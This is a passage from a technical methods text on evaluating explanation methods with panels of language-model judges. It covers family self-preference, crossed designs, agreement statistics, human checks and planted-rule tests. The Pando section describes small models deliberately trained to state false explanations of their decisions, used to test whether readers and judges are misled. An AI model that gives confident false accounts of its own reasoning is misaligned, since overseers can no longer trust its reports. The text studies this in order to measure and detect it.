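Each method needs a different kind of access. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares the weights of two models, which is impossible if a company keeps them private. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspected descendant, but token probabilities from the suspected ancestor. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on models remembering recent training examples better than earlier ones. It checks whether a model's behaviour or text reflects the order of the ancestor's training data, so the tester must know that order.

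These tests detect whether models are related by descent, not whether they make the same mistakes. The method in *Training Leaves Traces* separates fine-tuned and compressed copies from independently trained models, but it counts distilled models as independent because they have their own weights, and those are the models that might share a judge's preferences. A positive result is a good reason to treat two brands as one family, but after a negative result the researcher still has to compare the models' errors.

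### Rules for selecting the panel

The researcher should first choose models from several families, including at least one with no known link to the explainer or the explained model. Checking whether the judges' errors correlate does not replace this step, because the correlations may not reveal a judge's preference for its own family. A model known to derive from another should be grouped with it, so a Qwen model distilled from GPT-4o's answers counts as a relative of both Qwen and GPT-4o.

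A pilot can then show which candidates duplicate each other. Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 items. If two candidates make nearly the same errors, one can be dropped, even if both are excellent. Li, Yu and Li tested this by scoring all 201,376 possible panels of five from their 32 judges. They started with the five most accurate judges and replaced at most two. On four datasets, the best replacements raised the panel's accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points and a measure of the variety in its errors by 28% to 56%. In these panels and similar ones of seven, the judges removed ranked first to sixth in accuracy, and their replacements ranked 15th to 32nd. The researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

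The judges on the panel should be similarly capable, but they don't have to be the most capable models available. If the judge from the explainer's family is much stronger than the others, its strength could look like a family effect. Small differences matter less, and a slightly weaker judge can be the better choice if its errors are less correlated with those of the other judges. Suppose two judges each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The variance of their average is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6)/4 = 0.80. Replacing one with a judge whose error variance is 1.3, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the other's, lowers this to 0.63.

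A judge that answers at random would also look good by this standard, because its errors don't correlate with the other judges' errors. If one of three judges with correlations of 0.5 is replaced by a random one, the average correlation falls to 0.17 and the effective number rises from 1.5 to 2.25, although the panel has become worse. The researcher therefore has to check competence first. For the loan narratives, the check could use pairs in which one narrative is accurate and the other reverses the direction of every feature. Any competent judge should prefer the accurate one. As with weak predictors, the researcher should set the pass mark before seeing any scores for the methods. Awuni and colleagues followed this order when they excluded Falcon for its many ties. The judges they kept called only 3.4% of comparisons ties on average.

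Each model's exact version needs to stay the same throughout the study. Li and colleagues had to switch from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.0 for a later experiment on preference leakage because Google had withdrawn the older model. Li, Yu and Li add that the model name in a request does not prove which version the provider ran. Including some judges with downloadable weights lets researchers repeat at least part of the study. For the others, researchers can save every response with its date and periodically rerun a few fixed items to detect changes.

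The last decision is whether to spend the remaining budget on another family or on more items. For a comparison of two methods, the variance of the estimated difference is roughly

a / N + b / K

where N is the number of judges, K is the number of items, a is the variance in how much individual judges lean towards one method, and b is the variance of the difference between the methods from item to item. This leaves out random noise in single scores, which shrinks equally either way. The table assumes scores out of five, with a = 0.04 and b = 1.

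| Starting panel | Variance at the start | With twice the judges | With twice the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 judges, 30 items | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| 3 judges, 100 items | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.018 |

With these values, adding items is the better choice below 75 items, and adding judges is better above that. If the judges' leanings are correlated, N should be the effective number of judges, which makes an additional judge less valuable. Adding judges or items will not remove a leaning that all the judges share.

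## Crossing the roles and analysing the scores

After choosing the panel, the researcher has to decide which judge scores which explanations. An invented example shows how much this decision matters. Three model families each supply a judge and a model to be explained. In method A, the explained model writes a rationale for its own decision, and method B is a table of feature attributions. Every judge scores both methods out of 100 on all three explained models. Each cell in the results table gives the average score for A minus the average score for B, so a positive number means the rationale scored higher.

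| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Judge 3 | −1 | −1 | 5 | 1 |

In the diagonal (same-family) cells, the rationale comes from the judge's own family. These cells average (9 + 8 + 5)/3 = 7.3 points, while the six cross-family cells average 1.3. The three judges' general leanings towards rationales are worth 3, 2 and −1 points, and each judge adds 6 points when the rationale comes from its own family.

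On average, all three judges favour the rationale, so a study that published only the right-hand column would seem to show that they agree. But Judge 3 prefers the attribution table for both models outside its family, and its average is positive only because it favours the rationale by 5 points for its own family's model.

### What each layout costs

With 100 cases per explained model, the two methods produce 600 explanations. One judge could score them all in 600 judgements, but that would fill only one row of the grid. The table compares three ways to learn more.

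| Layout | Judgements | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, then a second judge rescores everything | 1,200 | Whether the result depends on the judge | Whether a shared family caused the difference |
| Cross-family cells only | 1,200 | The result when no judge scores its own family | The size of the family preference |
| Crossed panel | 1,800 | The result with and without same-family cells | Which judges are right |

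Swapping the judge is the easiest check to add to a finished study, and a sample of the cases may be enough. In the example, Judge 1 gives Model 1's rationales a 9-point lead. Judge 2 would give them a 2-point lead, and Judge 3 would put them 1 point behind. Family preference accounts for 6 points of each drop and differences in the judges' general leanings for the rest, but a researcher couldn't work out that split from two scores alone. An unchanged score wouldn't rule out family preference in Judge 1, because an outside judge that strongly favours rationales could also give a 9-point lead.

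*Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies the practices of wargame umpires to AI judges, reports that replacing the only judge changed the outcome for 7.9% of submissions, while dropping one judge from a panel of four changed it in 3.8% of cases. The paper notes that these tests are not equal, because removing one judge of four is a smaller change than replacing the only one. A fairer test would replace one panel member with a fifth model.

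Leaving out the same-family cells gives the cross-family average of 1.3 directly and requires a third fewer judgements, but each explained model is then scored by a different set of judges. No judge distinguished between the two models outside its own family, yet the cross-family average is 0.5 for Model 1, 1.0 for Model 2 and 2.5 for Model 3. Rationales look most useful for Model 3 only because its average excludes Judge 3, the judge least favourable to rationales.

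*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how well 25 models support people in crisis, had a related problem when checking for family preference. Three judges vote on each response, and the researchers rescored each model that shared a family with a judge, leaving that judge out. This lowers scores even without family preference, because two judges form a majority only if both approve. If each judge independently approved 80% of responses, a majority of three would approve about 90%, but a pair would approve only 64%. The researchers therefore measured the drop from removing a judge on the 14 models with no judge from their family, and looked for family preference only in any larger drop among the other models. No model gained materially from having a judge from its own family, and the top model stayed first.

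In a crossed panel, the same judges grade the explanations of every model. Across all three judges in the example, the rationale's lead is 3.3 points for each explained model, so the apparent advantage for Model 3 disappears. The researcher can still leave out the same-family cells when calculating the lead itself. Prediction tests can use the same grid, where each cell contains the difference between the two methods' simulatability gains.

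Rotating the judges is an alternative that needs fewer judgements. Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench with five judgements per question. They treated the ranking from all their data as correct and counted how often each way of assigning judges put a different model first.

| Use of the five judgements | Wrong model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 51% |
| Five judges score the same answer | 27% |
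| Five judges score one answer each | 20% |

Rotation did best because it cancelled the judges' average severity and covered more answers. But the test measures only how well each layout recovers the panel's opinion, including any error that all five judges share.

In the invented study, rotation would need only 600 judgements and would still fill all nine cells, with about 33 cases in each. The same judge would have to score both explanations of a case, or the judge's severity would not cancel. But the cells would be noisier, and the researcher could no longer compare two judges on the same text.

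### Correlated judges with different winners

A high correlation between two judges' scores doesn't show that they favour the same method, although researchers sometimes use it to defend relying on a single judge. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and a small bonus for one method barely affects it. Suppose scores vary from case to case with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one judge puts method B ahead of method A by 0.1 points. A second judge gives the same scores but adds 0.3 to every explanation from method A, which puts A ahead by 0.2. The correlation between the two judges' scores is still 0.99.

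Large differences between strong and weak candidates can also hide a disagreement about which candidate is best. In the MT-Bench data from Zhu and colleagues, the average scores that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the five models have a correlation of 0.95, yet each judge ranked its own model first. Most of the correlation arises because both judges scored the Llama and Qwen models much lower than the rest. Among the other three models, the correlation is 0.21.

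A high correlation with human scores can be misleading too. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, and 36 of them had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 reached the study's top tier once it measured agreement on the verdicts. When comparing two methods, it is more useful to correlate the judges' A-minus-B score differences case by case and check which method each judge prefers on average.

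### Families as a sample

The cross-family lead of 1.3 points needs a confidence interval, whose width depends on what the researcher treats as a sample. Researchers usually resample the cases. They draw a new set at random from the old ones, with repeats allowed, recalculate the lead, and do this thousands of times. If the lead varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 10 points, 300 cases give an interval of about 0.2 to 2.5. With 30,000 cases, the interval would shrink to between 1.2 and 1.4.

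Both intervals exclude zero, but they apply only to these three judges. Every resample contains the same judges, so differences between them don't widen the intervals. The intervals show how the lead might change with new cases, but not how it might change with a judge from a fourth family.

To cover other families, the researcher has to treat the judges as a sample. Their cross-family averages are 3, 2 and −1, with a mean of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 2.08. With only three values, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 4.30 from the t distribution, instead of the familiar 1.96:

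1.33 ± 4.30 × 2.08/√3 = −3.8 to 6.5

So with judges from other families, the rationale could be several points better or worse than the attribution table. If the mean and spread stayed the same, the researcher would need 12 families for the interval to exclude zero. The calculation also assumes that each family's leaning is independent of the others'. If families share leanings, the effective number of judges is lower and this interval is too narrow.

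One objection is that a limited number of developers make capable models, so families are not a sample from an endless supply. If the claim covers a fixed list of eight families, and the researcher picked three at random, correcting for the size of the list narrows the interval to about −2.8 to 5.4. If the claim covers only the three judges tested, the narrow interval from resampling cases is the right one, but the researcher has to state that limit in the report.

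If two judges come from the same family, their scores should be averaged and counted as one in this calculation. In a test with five open-weight judges, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between families as within them, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale.

Anand also has evidence that the choice of judge sometimes matters little. He calculated the highest reliability that a single judge could reach with unlimited test items, on a scale from 0 to 1. For six current judges scoring against a general rubric, it was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the benchmark. When four judges instead chose the better of two answers, it was 0.99. Asking judges to compare answers rather than score them may therefore do more for reliability than adding judges. But a crossed panel is still needed for such comparisons, because Anand's main panel covered only two families and Awuni and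 colleagues found family preference when judges chose between answers.

### Leaving out one family at a time

Leave-one-family-out analysis shows how much the result depends on any one family. The researcher removes a family, both as judge and as explained model, and recalculates the cross-family average. In the example, the lead is 0.5 points without family 1, 1.0 without family 2 and 2.5 without family 3. Removing only the judge gives the same figures here.

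All three figures are positive even though Judge 3 prefers the attribution table, because each average still includes at least one judge that prefers rationales. Three positive figures are therefore weak evidence that every family agrees. The range is more informative, since the lead is five times as large without family 3 as without family 1. In the four-family study by Awuni and colleagues, the overall family preference was 6.7 points. Removing the Qwen judge nearly halved it, but removing any other judge raised it to between 7.1 and 9.1 points.

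*AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark for novelty in models' output, decided in advance to count its ranking as stable if the left-out judge's ranking has a rank correlation of at least 0.9 with that of the remaining judges. Setting the threshold beforehand prevents researchers from choosing one that suits their results, but the same threshold can be strict or lenient depending on the number of candidates. With four explanation methods, any change of order brings the correlation below 0.9. With 20, the top two could trade places and the correlation would still be above 0.99. The benchmark also lists each model's rank with and without the judge from its own provider, which would reveal such a swap.

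### Kendall's W

Kendall's W summarises how far a whole panel agrees on a ranking. Each of m judges ranks n methods, and the researcher adds up the ranks that each method received. If S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, then, without ties,

W = 12S / [m² × (n³ − n)]

W is 1 if every judge gives the same order and 0 if every model's ranks add up to the same total. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of magistrate-level legal tasks, four judges ranked the models with a W of 0.984. A separate measure in the paper implies that two judges still ordered about 4% of model pairs differently, on average.

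The formula for W gives no special weight to first place. In the MT-Bench data from Zhu and colleagues, W is 0.84 for the four judges other than Qwen, although between them they ranked three different models first.

W is also coarse when the judges rank few methods. With three judges and two methods, it can only be 1 (if the judges are unanimous) or 0.11 (if they split two to one). In the invented example, it is 1 for the averages over all cells and 0.11 for the cross-family cells. It drops only because Judge 3's average moves from 1 to −1. Three judges choosing at random would produce a W of 1 a quarter of the time. For two or three methods, a list of each judge's ranking takes little more space than W and shows exactly where the judges disagree.

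### Agreement beyond chance

Judges giving verdicts such as "adequate" or "inadequate" will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same formula as the similarity measure of Goel and colleagues, but it estimates chance agreement from how often each judge gives each verdict, whereas theirs uses the judges' accuracy. Two judges that each approve 90% of loan narratives would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.17.

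*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges from nine providers with human labels, using about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, the judges matched people's choices 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one-third for three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie). But with chance agreement at one-third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The percentages exclude comparisons that people called ties, while the kappas apparently include them, so the judges' trouble with ties probably explains much of the gap.

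Kappa can also be low when judges agree on the ranking. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated legal reasoning produced under three settings. Their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.09 and 0.14 because almost every rating was near the top of the scale, yet all three ranked the settings in the same order.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and Gwet's AC1, which is less affected than kappa when one verdict dominates. For the two judges that each approve 90% of narratives and agree on 85%, AC1 is 0.82 and kappa is 0.17. A gap that wide usually means one verdict is very common, so the researcher should also report how often each judge gave it.

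### Repeated runs and answer order

The same judge may reach a different verdict when it scores the same text again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair disagreed with its own majority verdict. When the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, was set to zero, this fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At the normal setting, a single verdict matched the 50-run majority 87% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so the disagreement rates are probably higher than for most comparisons.

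Those 11 runs matter if the study needs a reliable verdict on each case. Comparing two methods requires only a reliable average. Adding new cases reduces the random noise in that average as much as repeating runs does, and it also reduces the error from variation between cases. One run per case is therefore usually enough, with repeats on a sample of cases to estimate the noise.

Repeating a comparison with one judge doesn't show what another judge would conclude. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, checked 15 pairs of models for which leaderboards, model tiers or similar evidence suggested which was better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the expected model won in all ten runs for 12 of the pairs. The expected model won with every judge that assessed the pair in only eight of the 15, even though the four judges came from just two families.

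Repeated judgements can also understate the noise if the service caches its replies. When Anand repeated his judgements, the service initially returned a stored copy of the original reply for 99.8% of them, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Researchers should therefore turn off caching before they measure noise.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that even genuine repeats do not measure the effect of the prompt. In Yagubyan's study, rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed the majority verdict in five of 20 tests.

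A consistent judge can still be biased by the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts, with a reliability of 0.992. But when they showed it each pair in both orders, the answers in one position won about 69% of the time, instead of the 50% expected without bias. A judge's model family does not predict its position bias, since the bias was 60 times as large in Gemini 2.5 Flash as in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

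In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini favoured response A on 21 of the 29 tasks, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the answer shown first. But GPT-4o-mini had written every response A, so it may have preferred its own text, as Yagubyan acknowledges. Showing every pair in both orders, and recording the position and writer of each preferred response, would separate the two effects.

### What to report

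Few papers publish enough detail for readers to check these effects. Among the papers in Anand's audit that compared systems using a language-model judge, 46% gave any measure of uncertainty, 20% stated whether they had repeated the evaluation, and 16% controlled the order of the answers. A report on a crossed panel should include:

- Every cell of the grid, with the scores for each method as well as the difference between them. Each cell needs its number of cases and runs, the exact version of the judge, and an interval from resampling the cases.
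- The same-family gap, which is 7.3 − 1.3 = 6.0 points in the example. Gaps for individual judges should allow for both the judge's general leaning and how well the method suits each explained model.
- The cross-family average and the leave-one-family-out results, which are 1.3 and then 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5 in the example. If the claim extends to other families, the average needs the interval that treats families as a sample.
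- Every reversal, meaning any judge, explained model or answer order for which a different method wins. In the example, Judge 3 prefers the attribution table for both models outside its family, so the report can't claim that all judges prefer rationales.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compares flat and hierarchical teams of AI agents. It reports each judge's result alongside the leave-one-out results. GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3 all scored the flat teams higher for strategic depth, by 0.10 to 0.24 points, but only GLM-5's difference was statistically significant on its own. A panel average would have hidden how much weaker the evidence from the other two judges was.

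## Checking the panel against humans and known answers

Judges from different families share many errors, so even a unanimous panel can be wrong, and a researcher can't detect this from the panel's scores alone. The researcher needs an *anchor*, a standard from outside the panel, such as human judgement or a rule planted in the model being explained.

In social-science measurement theory, a measure is *reliable* if it gives consistent results, for instance with different raters, and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a position paper on language-model judges, draws on this theory to argue that researchers have adopted such judges faster than they have tested either property. Agreement between model families is evidence that a panel is reliable, but the panel may still be measuring the wrong thing.

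*XAI-Arena* illustrates the gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches the explained model's actual reasoning. The researchers then gave the same 9,988 prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, and its faithfulness ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71 with GPT-5.4's. On that result alone, a study could have reported good agreement between two model families.

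The researchers also compared GPT's ratings with technical measures for SHAP and for LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar inputs. One measure is how much the prediction changes when the features that an explanation ranks highest are removed. Its correlation with the faithfulness ratings was only −0.13. The ratings correlated much more strongly (0.66 to 0.75) with stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, but a stable explanation can still be wrong.

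The methods' reputations might explain this pattern. The prompt named the method behind each explanation, and the choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings. GPT rated SHAP highest and LIME lowest without access to the explained model. Claude was presumably trained on much the same literature about both methods. Hiding the methods' names from the judges would be a simple way to test for this effect. The removal test is also imperfect because it can create unrealistic inputs, so the low correlation doesn't prove the ratings wrong.

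### Human ratings

For the human comparison in *XAI-Arena*, 48 people recruited online rated explanations of predictions about whether a telecoms customer would leave. The main analysis covers four text explanations, one from SHAP and one from DiCE for each of two models. DiCE lists changes to the customer's details that would change the prediction. Averaging the ratings of each explanation on each of eight qualities gave 32 pairs of human and GPT scores. The rank correlation between human and GPT scores was 0.69, and the two scores in a pair differed by 0.87 points on average.

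This correlation doesn't show that people and GPT rate the same explanations highly. Across the benchmark, GPT's average ratings ranged from 2.9 for actionability (how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step) to 5.7 for clarity. If people also rate explanations higher on clarity than on actionability, the 32 pairs will correlate even if people and GPT rank the explanations differently on each criterion.

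The correlations within each quality are more relevant to choosing a method. They were 1.0 for both simplicity and transparency, but −0.89 for actionability, where GPT ranked the four explanations in almost the opposite order to people. These figures are very uncertain because a random ranking of four explanations, without ties, would match perfectly one time in 24. A second model family would have given little warning of the possible problem with actionability, because GPT's and Claude's ratings of it correlated at 0.54.

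*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on a simpler task. A neural network sorted irises into two species using four measurements. In separate tasks, 38 people saw a LIME explanation, similar flowers from the training data, or no explanation for each of six flowers. They named the species and rated their agreement with five statements about understanding, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trust. GPT-4o and a small Mistral model each completed the same tasks 38 times.

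Both models rated having no explanation lower than either real explanation, and people also clearly distinguished it from the real ones in their ratings. The table shows how many of each model's five average ratings differed significantly from people's.

| Judge | LIME | Similar flowers | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mistral | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

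GPT-4o was the better substitute for people on LIME and Mistral was better on similar flowers, so either could distort a comparison of the two methods. People's ratings of understanding, satisfaction, completeness and usefulness did not differ significantly between LIME and similar flowers, but GPT-4o's differed on all four and Mistral's on three.

The significance tests treat 38 runs of one model like 38 people, which makes the models' ratings look more certain than they are. The F statistic compares the variation between types of explanation with the variation between responses. For understanding, the F statistic was 23 for people and 5,385 for GPT-4o, because repeated runs of one model vary far less than different people do.

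The models' ratings didn't always match their behaviour. GPT-4o rated usefulness much lower when it had no explanation, but its accuracy in naming the species didn't change significantly, whereas people's accuracy did. GPT-4o could probably name the species without the explanations, because every task included the average measurements of both species.

### Human forecasts

People can also serve as predictors. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth tested 28 volunteers on yes/no questions that GPT-4 had answered. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to related follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them.

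With the explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of five, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The gain is about 14 more correct forecasts out of 700, which could be due to chance. A study that measured only confidence would have made the explanations look very successful. If an explanation is meant to help people predict a model, their forecasts are a better standard for checking the panel than their opinions of the explanation.

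GPT-4.1 did the same kind of task and appeared to benefit far more than people did. Averaged over the seven types of follow-up question, its accuracy rose 15.9 points, from 54.0% to 69.9%, when it could read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. But people had to choose an answer, while GPT-4.1 could decline to make a forecast, which counted as an error. It made a forecast in 64% of cases without the reasoning and 81% with it.

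Replacing each refusal with a coin flip makes the comparison fairer. GPT-4.1's accuracy would then rise by 7.3 points, from 72.0% to 79.3%. More than half of the original gain came from making more forecasts. When GPT-4.1 made a forecast, it was right about 84% of the time without the reasoning and 86% with it.

The remaining gap between people and GPT-4.1 is hard to interpret, partly because the volunteers saw only a sample of the questions. The explained model and both predictors, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5, also came from OpenAI. A same-family advantage probably explains little of the gain, because with justifications written after the answer, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by about 19 points when predicting GPT-4 and 20 points when predicting Llama 3.3, before any correction for refusals. But without a predictor from another developer, the study can't rule out such an advantage.

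Explanations also helped people and models on different kinds of questions. When the follow-up question included extra facts, explanations raised people's accuracy by 6 points and GPT-4.1's by only 1 (based on its uncorrected scores for step-by-step reasoning). When a language model had written the follow-up, people's accuracy hardly changed, while GPT-4.1's rose by 15 to 21 points. On questions both answered, GPT-4.1 made the same forecast as people only about 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

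### When people are the wrong standard

Human ratings can be used to check the panel only on qualities that people can judge. A loan applicant can tell whether a narrative is clear, but she can't tell any better than a language-model judge whether it describes the random forest accurately. The 48 people who rated faithfulness in *XAI-Arena* had the same limitation. Their ranking of the four explanations had a correlation of 0.80 with GPT's, but neither the raters nor GPT could check the explanations against the model.

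People are also the wrong standard when the intended reader is a language model. Suppose an automated auditor reads a list of 45 attributions and predicts which loans the random forest will refuse. Most people would find the list unreadable, but that doesn't matter if it improves the auditor's predictions. The test should use the models that will do the auditing and compare their predictions with the forest's actual decisions. Conversely, an explanation that helped GPT-4.1 may not help applicants.

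The choice of human raters also matters. Hong and Roth's volunteers were students and doctoral researchers, most of whom used language models frequently, and Wang and colleagues recruited mainly researchers and students. Neither group can stand in for loan applicants without further evidence. Each item also needs several human raters, because people disagree too, as they did in the four-family study by Awuni and colleagues.

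### Rules planted in the model

A researcher can check whether an explanation is true by training a model to follow a known rule. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) did this with 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Each version learned to make yes/no decisions from ten fields, such as whether to buy a car given its colour, horsepower and other details. A hidden rule determined the decision from one to four of those fields. The team kept only models that followed their rule in more than 95% of validation cases.

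Some models learned to state their true rule, some learned to state a false rule based on unrelated fields, and others had no training in explaining themselves. The false explanations were as specific and confident as the true ones.

In each test, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the Gemma model's decisions and wrote the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to the other 90 inputs, and the score was the share of Gemma's decisions GPT-4.1 predicted correctly. Zhong and colleagues ran 18 variants of the test, which differed in the extra information GPT-5.1 received. The table gives the average percentage accuracy for the main variants.

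| Information added to the ten examples | Models with no explanation training | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
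| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients measure how sensitive the decision is to each field, and relevance patching is a related method that also scores each field. Both helped in all three groups. The logit lens translates the model's intermediate states into words, and circuit tracing maps how its internal features affect one another. Neither improved much on the ten examples alone, and the sparse autoencoder features did not either.

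Of the information added, the model's own explanation helped most when it was true and least when it was false. With false explanations, accuracy was slightly lower than with no extra information. The effect was clearer in the inferred rules, where GPT-5.1 mentioned fields from the false explanation 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. A confident explanation could therefore mislead a strong reader even when that reader could see ten of the model's real decisions.

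The same material could test a panel of judges, though Zhong and colleagues didn't use it that way. Each judge would see some of a model's decisions and two explanations, one true and one false. A judge that often picks the false one is responding to something other than accuracy. If judges from every family pick it, their agreement isn't evidence of accuracy on that question.

Planted rules are much simpler than most real behaviour. The ones here used a few clearly labelled fields, and the models being explained were small, so a method that finds them may still fail on a large model whose decisions depend on less obvious features. Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a method that can't find a simple planted rule is unlikely to find a harder one.

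### A known answer still needs a reader

The planted rule determines the right answer, but the score also depends on how well the reader uses the information. Every language-model variant in *Pando* used GPT-5.1 to infer the rule and GPT-4.1 to apply it. The readers didn't share a family with the explained model, but every method's score depended on OpenAI models. Claude or Qwen readers might make better use of circuit tracing, which could change how the methods rank.

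There is some evidence that the readers limited the scores. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that finds decision trees consistent with the ten examples and lets them vote on each new case. It averaged 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups, 2 to 3.5 points higher than the language models that saw only the same examples. The program had the advantage of being designed for decision trees, but its results show that the examples contained more information than GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 used.

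Adding relevance patching to the examples helped much more with finding the fields than with predicting decisions, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the improvement. For rules with four fields, it raised a score for naming the right fields from 34.0 to 56.7 out of 100, but raised accuracy in predicting decisions only from 57.2% to 60.8%. The researchers attribute the difference to how hard it is to recover exact thresholds, such as the horsepower at which a decision changes.

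A researcher can sometimes test an explanation method without having a language model read the explanations. Zhong and colleagues checked how often a method gave a field in the rule a higher score than a field outside it, where guessing would be right half the time. Gradients and relevance patching were right more than 79% of the time, but scores based on sparse autoencoders did no better than guessing. GPT-5.1's reading ability therefore can't be the only reason that sparse autoencoder features failed to help. This check needs a numerical score for each field, so written explanations still need readers from several model families.

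Some planted models should also be held out of development. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try to improve the procedure over about 25 hours, using only the models that decide on car purchases. The best of its 78 versions beat relevance patching by 2.0 points on those models and by 1.4 points on models that make other kinds of decisions. Only the second figure measures how much of the improvement carries over to new cases.

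### Correcting or rejecting the panel's scores

A small human sample can correct a much larger set of panel scores. The researcher picks cases at random, has people score both explanation methods on them, and measures how far the panel's lead for one method differs from the human lead:

corrected lead = panel's lead on all cases + (human lead − panel's lead on the sampled cases)

Suppose the panel scores methods A and B out of 100 on 1,000 cases, and A leads by 6.0 points. On a random sample of 100 cases, A leads by 6.5 points in the panel's scores but only 2.5 in people's scores. The panel therefore overstates A's lead by about 4.0 points, and the corrected lead is 6.0 − 4.0 = 2.0 points.

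The correction is also uncertain. If the difference between the human lead and the panel's lead has a standard deviation of 12 points from case to case, its average over 100 cases has a standard error of 12/√100 = 1.2. Including the smaller uncertainty from the 1,000 panel scores, the 95% interval for the corrected lead runs from about −0.4 to 4.4. This interval includes zero, so A's lead, which was clear from the panel scores alone, is no longer established. If the corrected lead and the spread stayed the same, the researcher would need human scores for a little over 150 cases to exclude zero.

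The panel is useful here only if its scores vary with people's scores from case to case. If the human lead has a standard deviation of 15 points, the 100 human scores alone give a standard error of 1.5, so adding the panel improves the estimate a little. If the difference between the human and panel leads had a standard deviation of 15 points or more, the panel would add nothing, and the researcher should report the human result alone.

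The sample should cover both same-family and cross-family cells, since the panel's scores may inflate the lead more in one than in the other. It must also be random, because if people score only the cases on which the judges disagree, the correction won't apply to the rest.

Planted rules are better for rejecting a panel than for correcting it. A panel that exaggerates a method's lead by 4 points on simple planted rules may exaggerate it by a different amount on real loan decisions, so subtracting 4 points from the lead it reports there isn't justified. But if the judges can't tell true explanations from false ones when the rule is known, their ratings shouldn't count as evidence of faithfulness elsewhere. The researcher should apply the pass mark to each judge separately, because a good average can hide a judge that is only guessing.

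## Applying the checks to descriptions of internal features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders because the individual numbers inside a language model rarely have a clear meaning of their own. In its basic form, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SAEBench*, the autoencoder takes the list of numbers x that the model computes for one token and converts it into a longer list h, with one entry for each feature:

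h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and x̂ is an approximation of x rebuilt from the features. Training adjusts W and b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises errors in the approximation, and the second penalises total feature activity, so most features stay at zero on any given token. One autoencoder for the 8-billion-parameter Swiss model Apertus turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, of which about 160 are active at a time. Training doesn't label the features, so someone has to work out what each one responds to.

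The automated pipeline uses language models as the explainer and the scorer. The explainer describes a feature from passages that activate it. In most versions of the test, the scorer then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages.

Four kinds of score are in common use:

| Score | The scorer's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the feature is active | Correlation with the real activity (0 is chance) |
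| Detection | Say which passages activate the feature | 0 to 1 (0.5 is chance) |
| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description | 0 to 1 (0.5 is chance) |
| Purity | Rate how clearly each passage expresses the description | 0 to 1, higher if the most active passages fit best |

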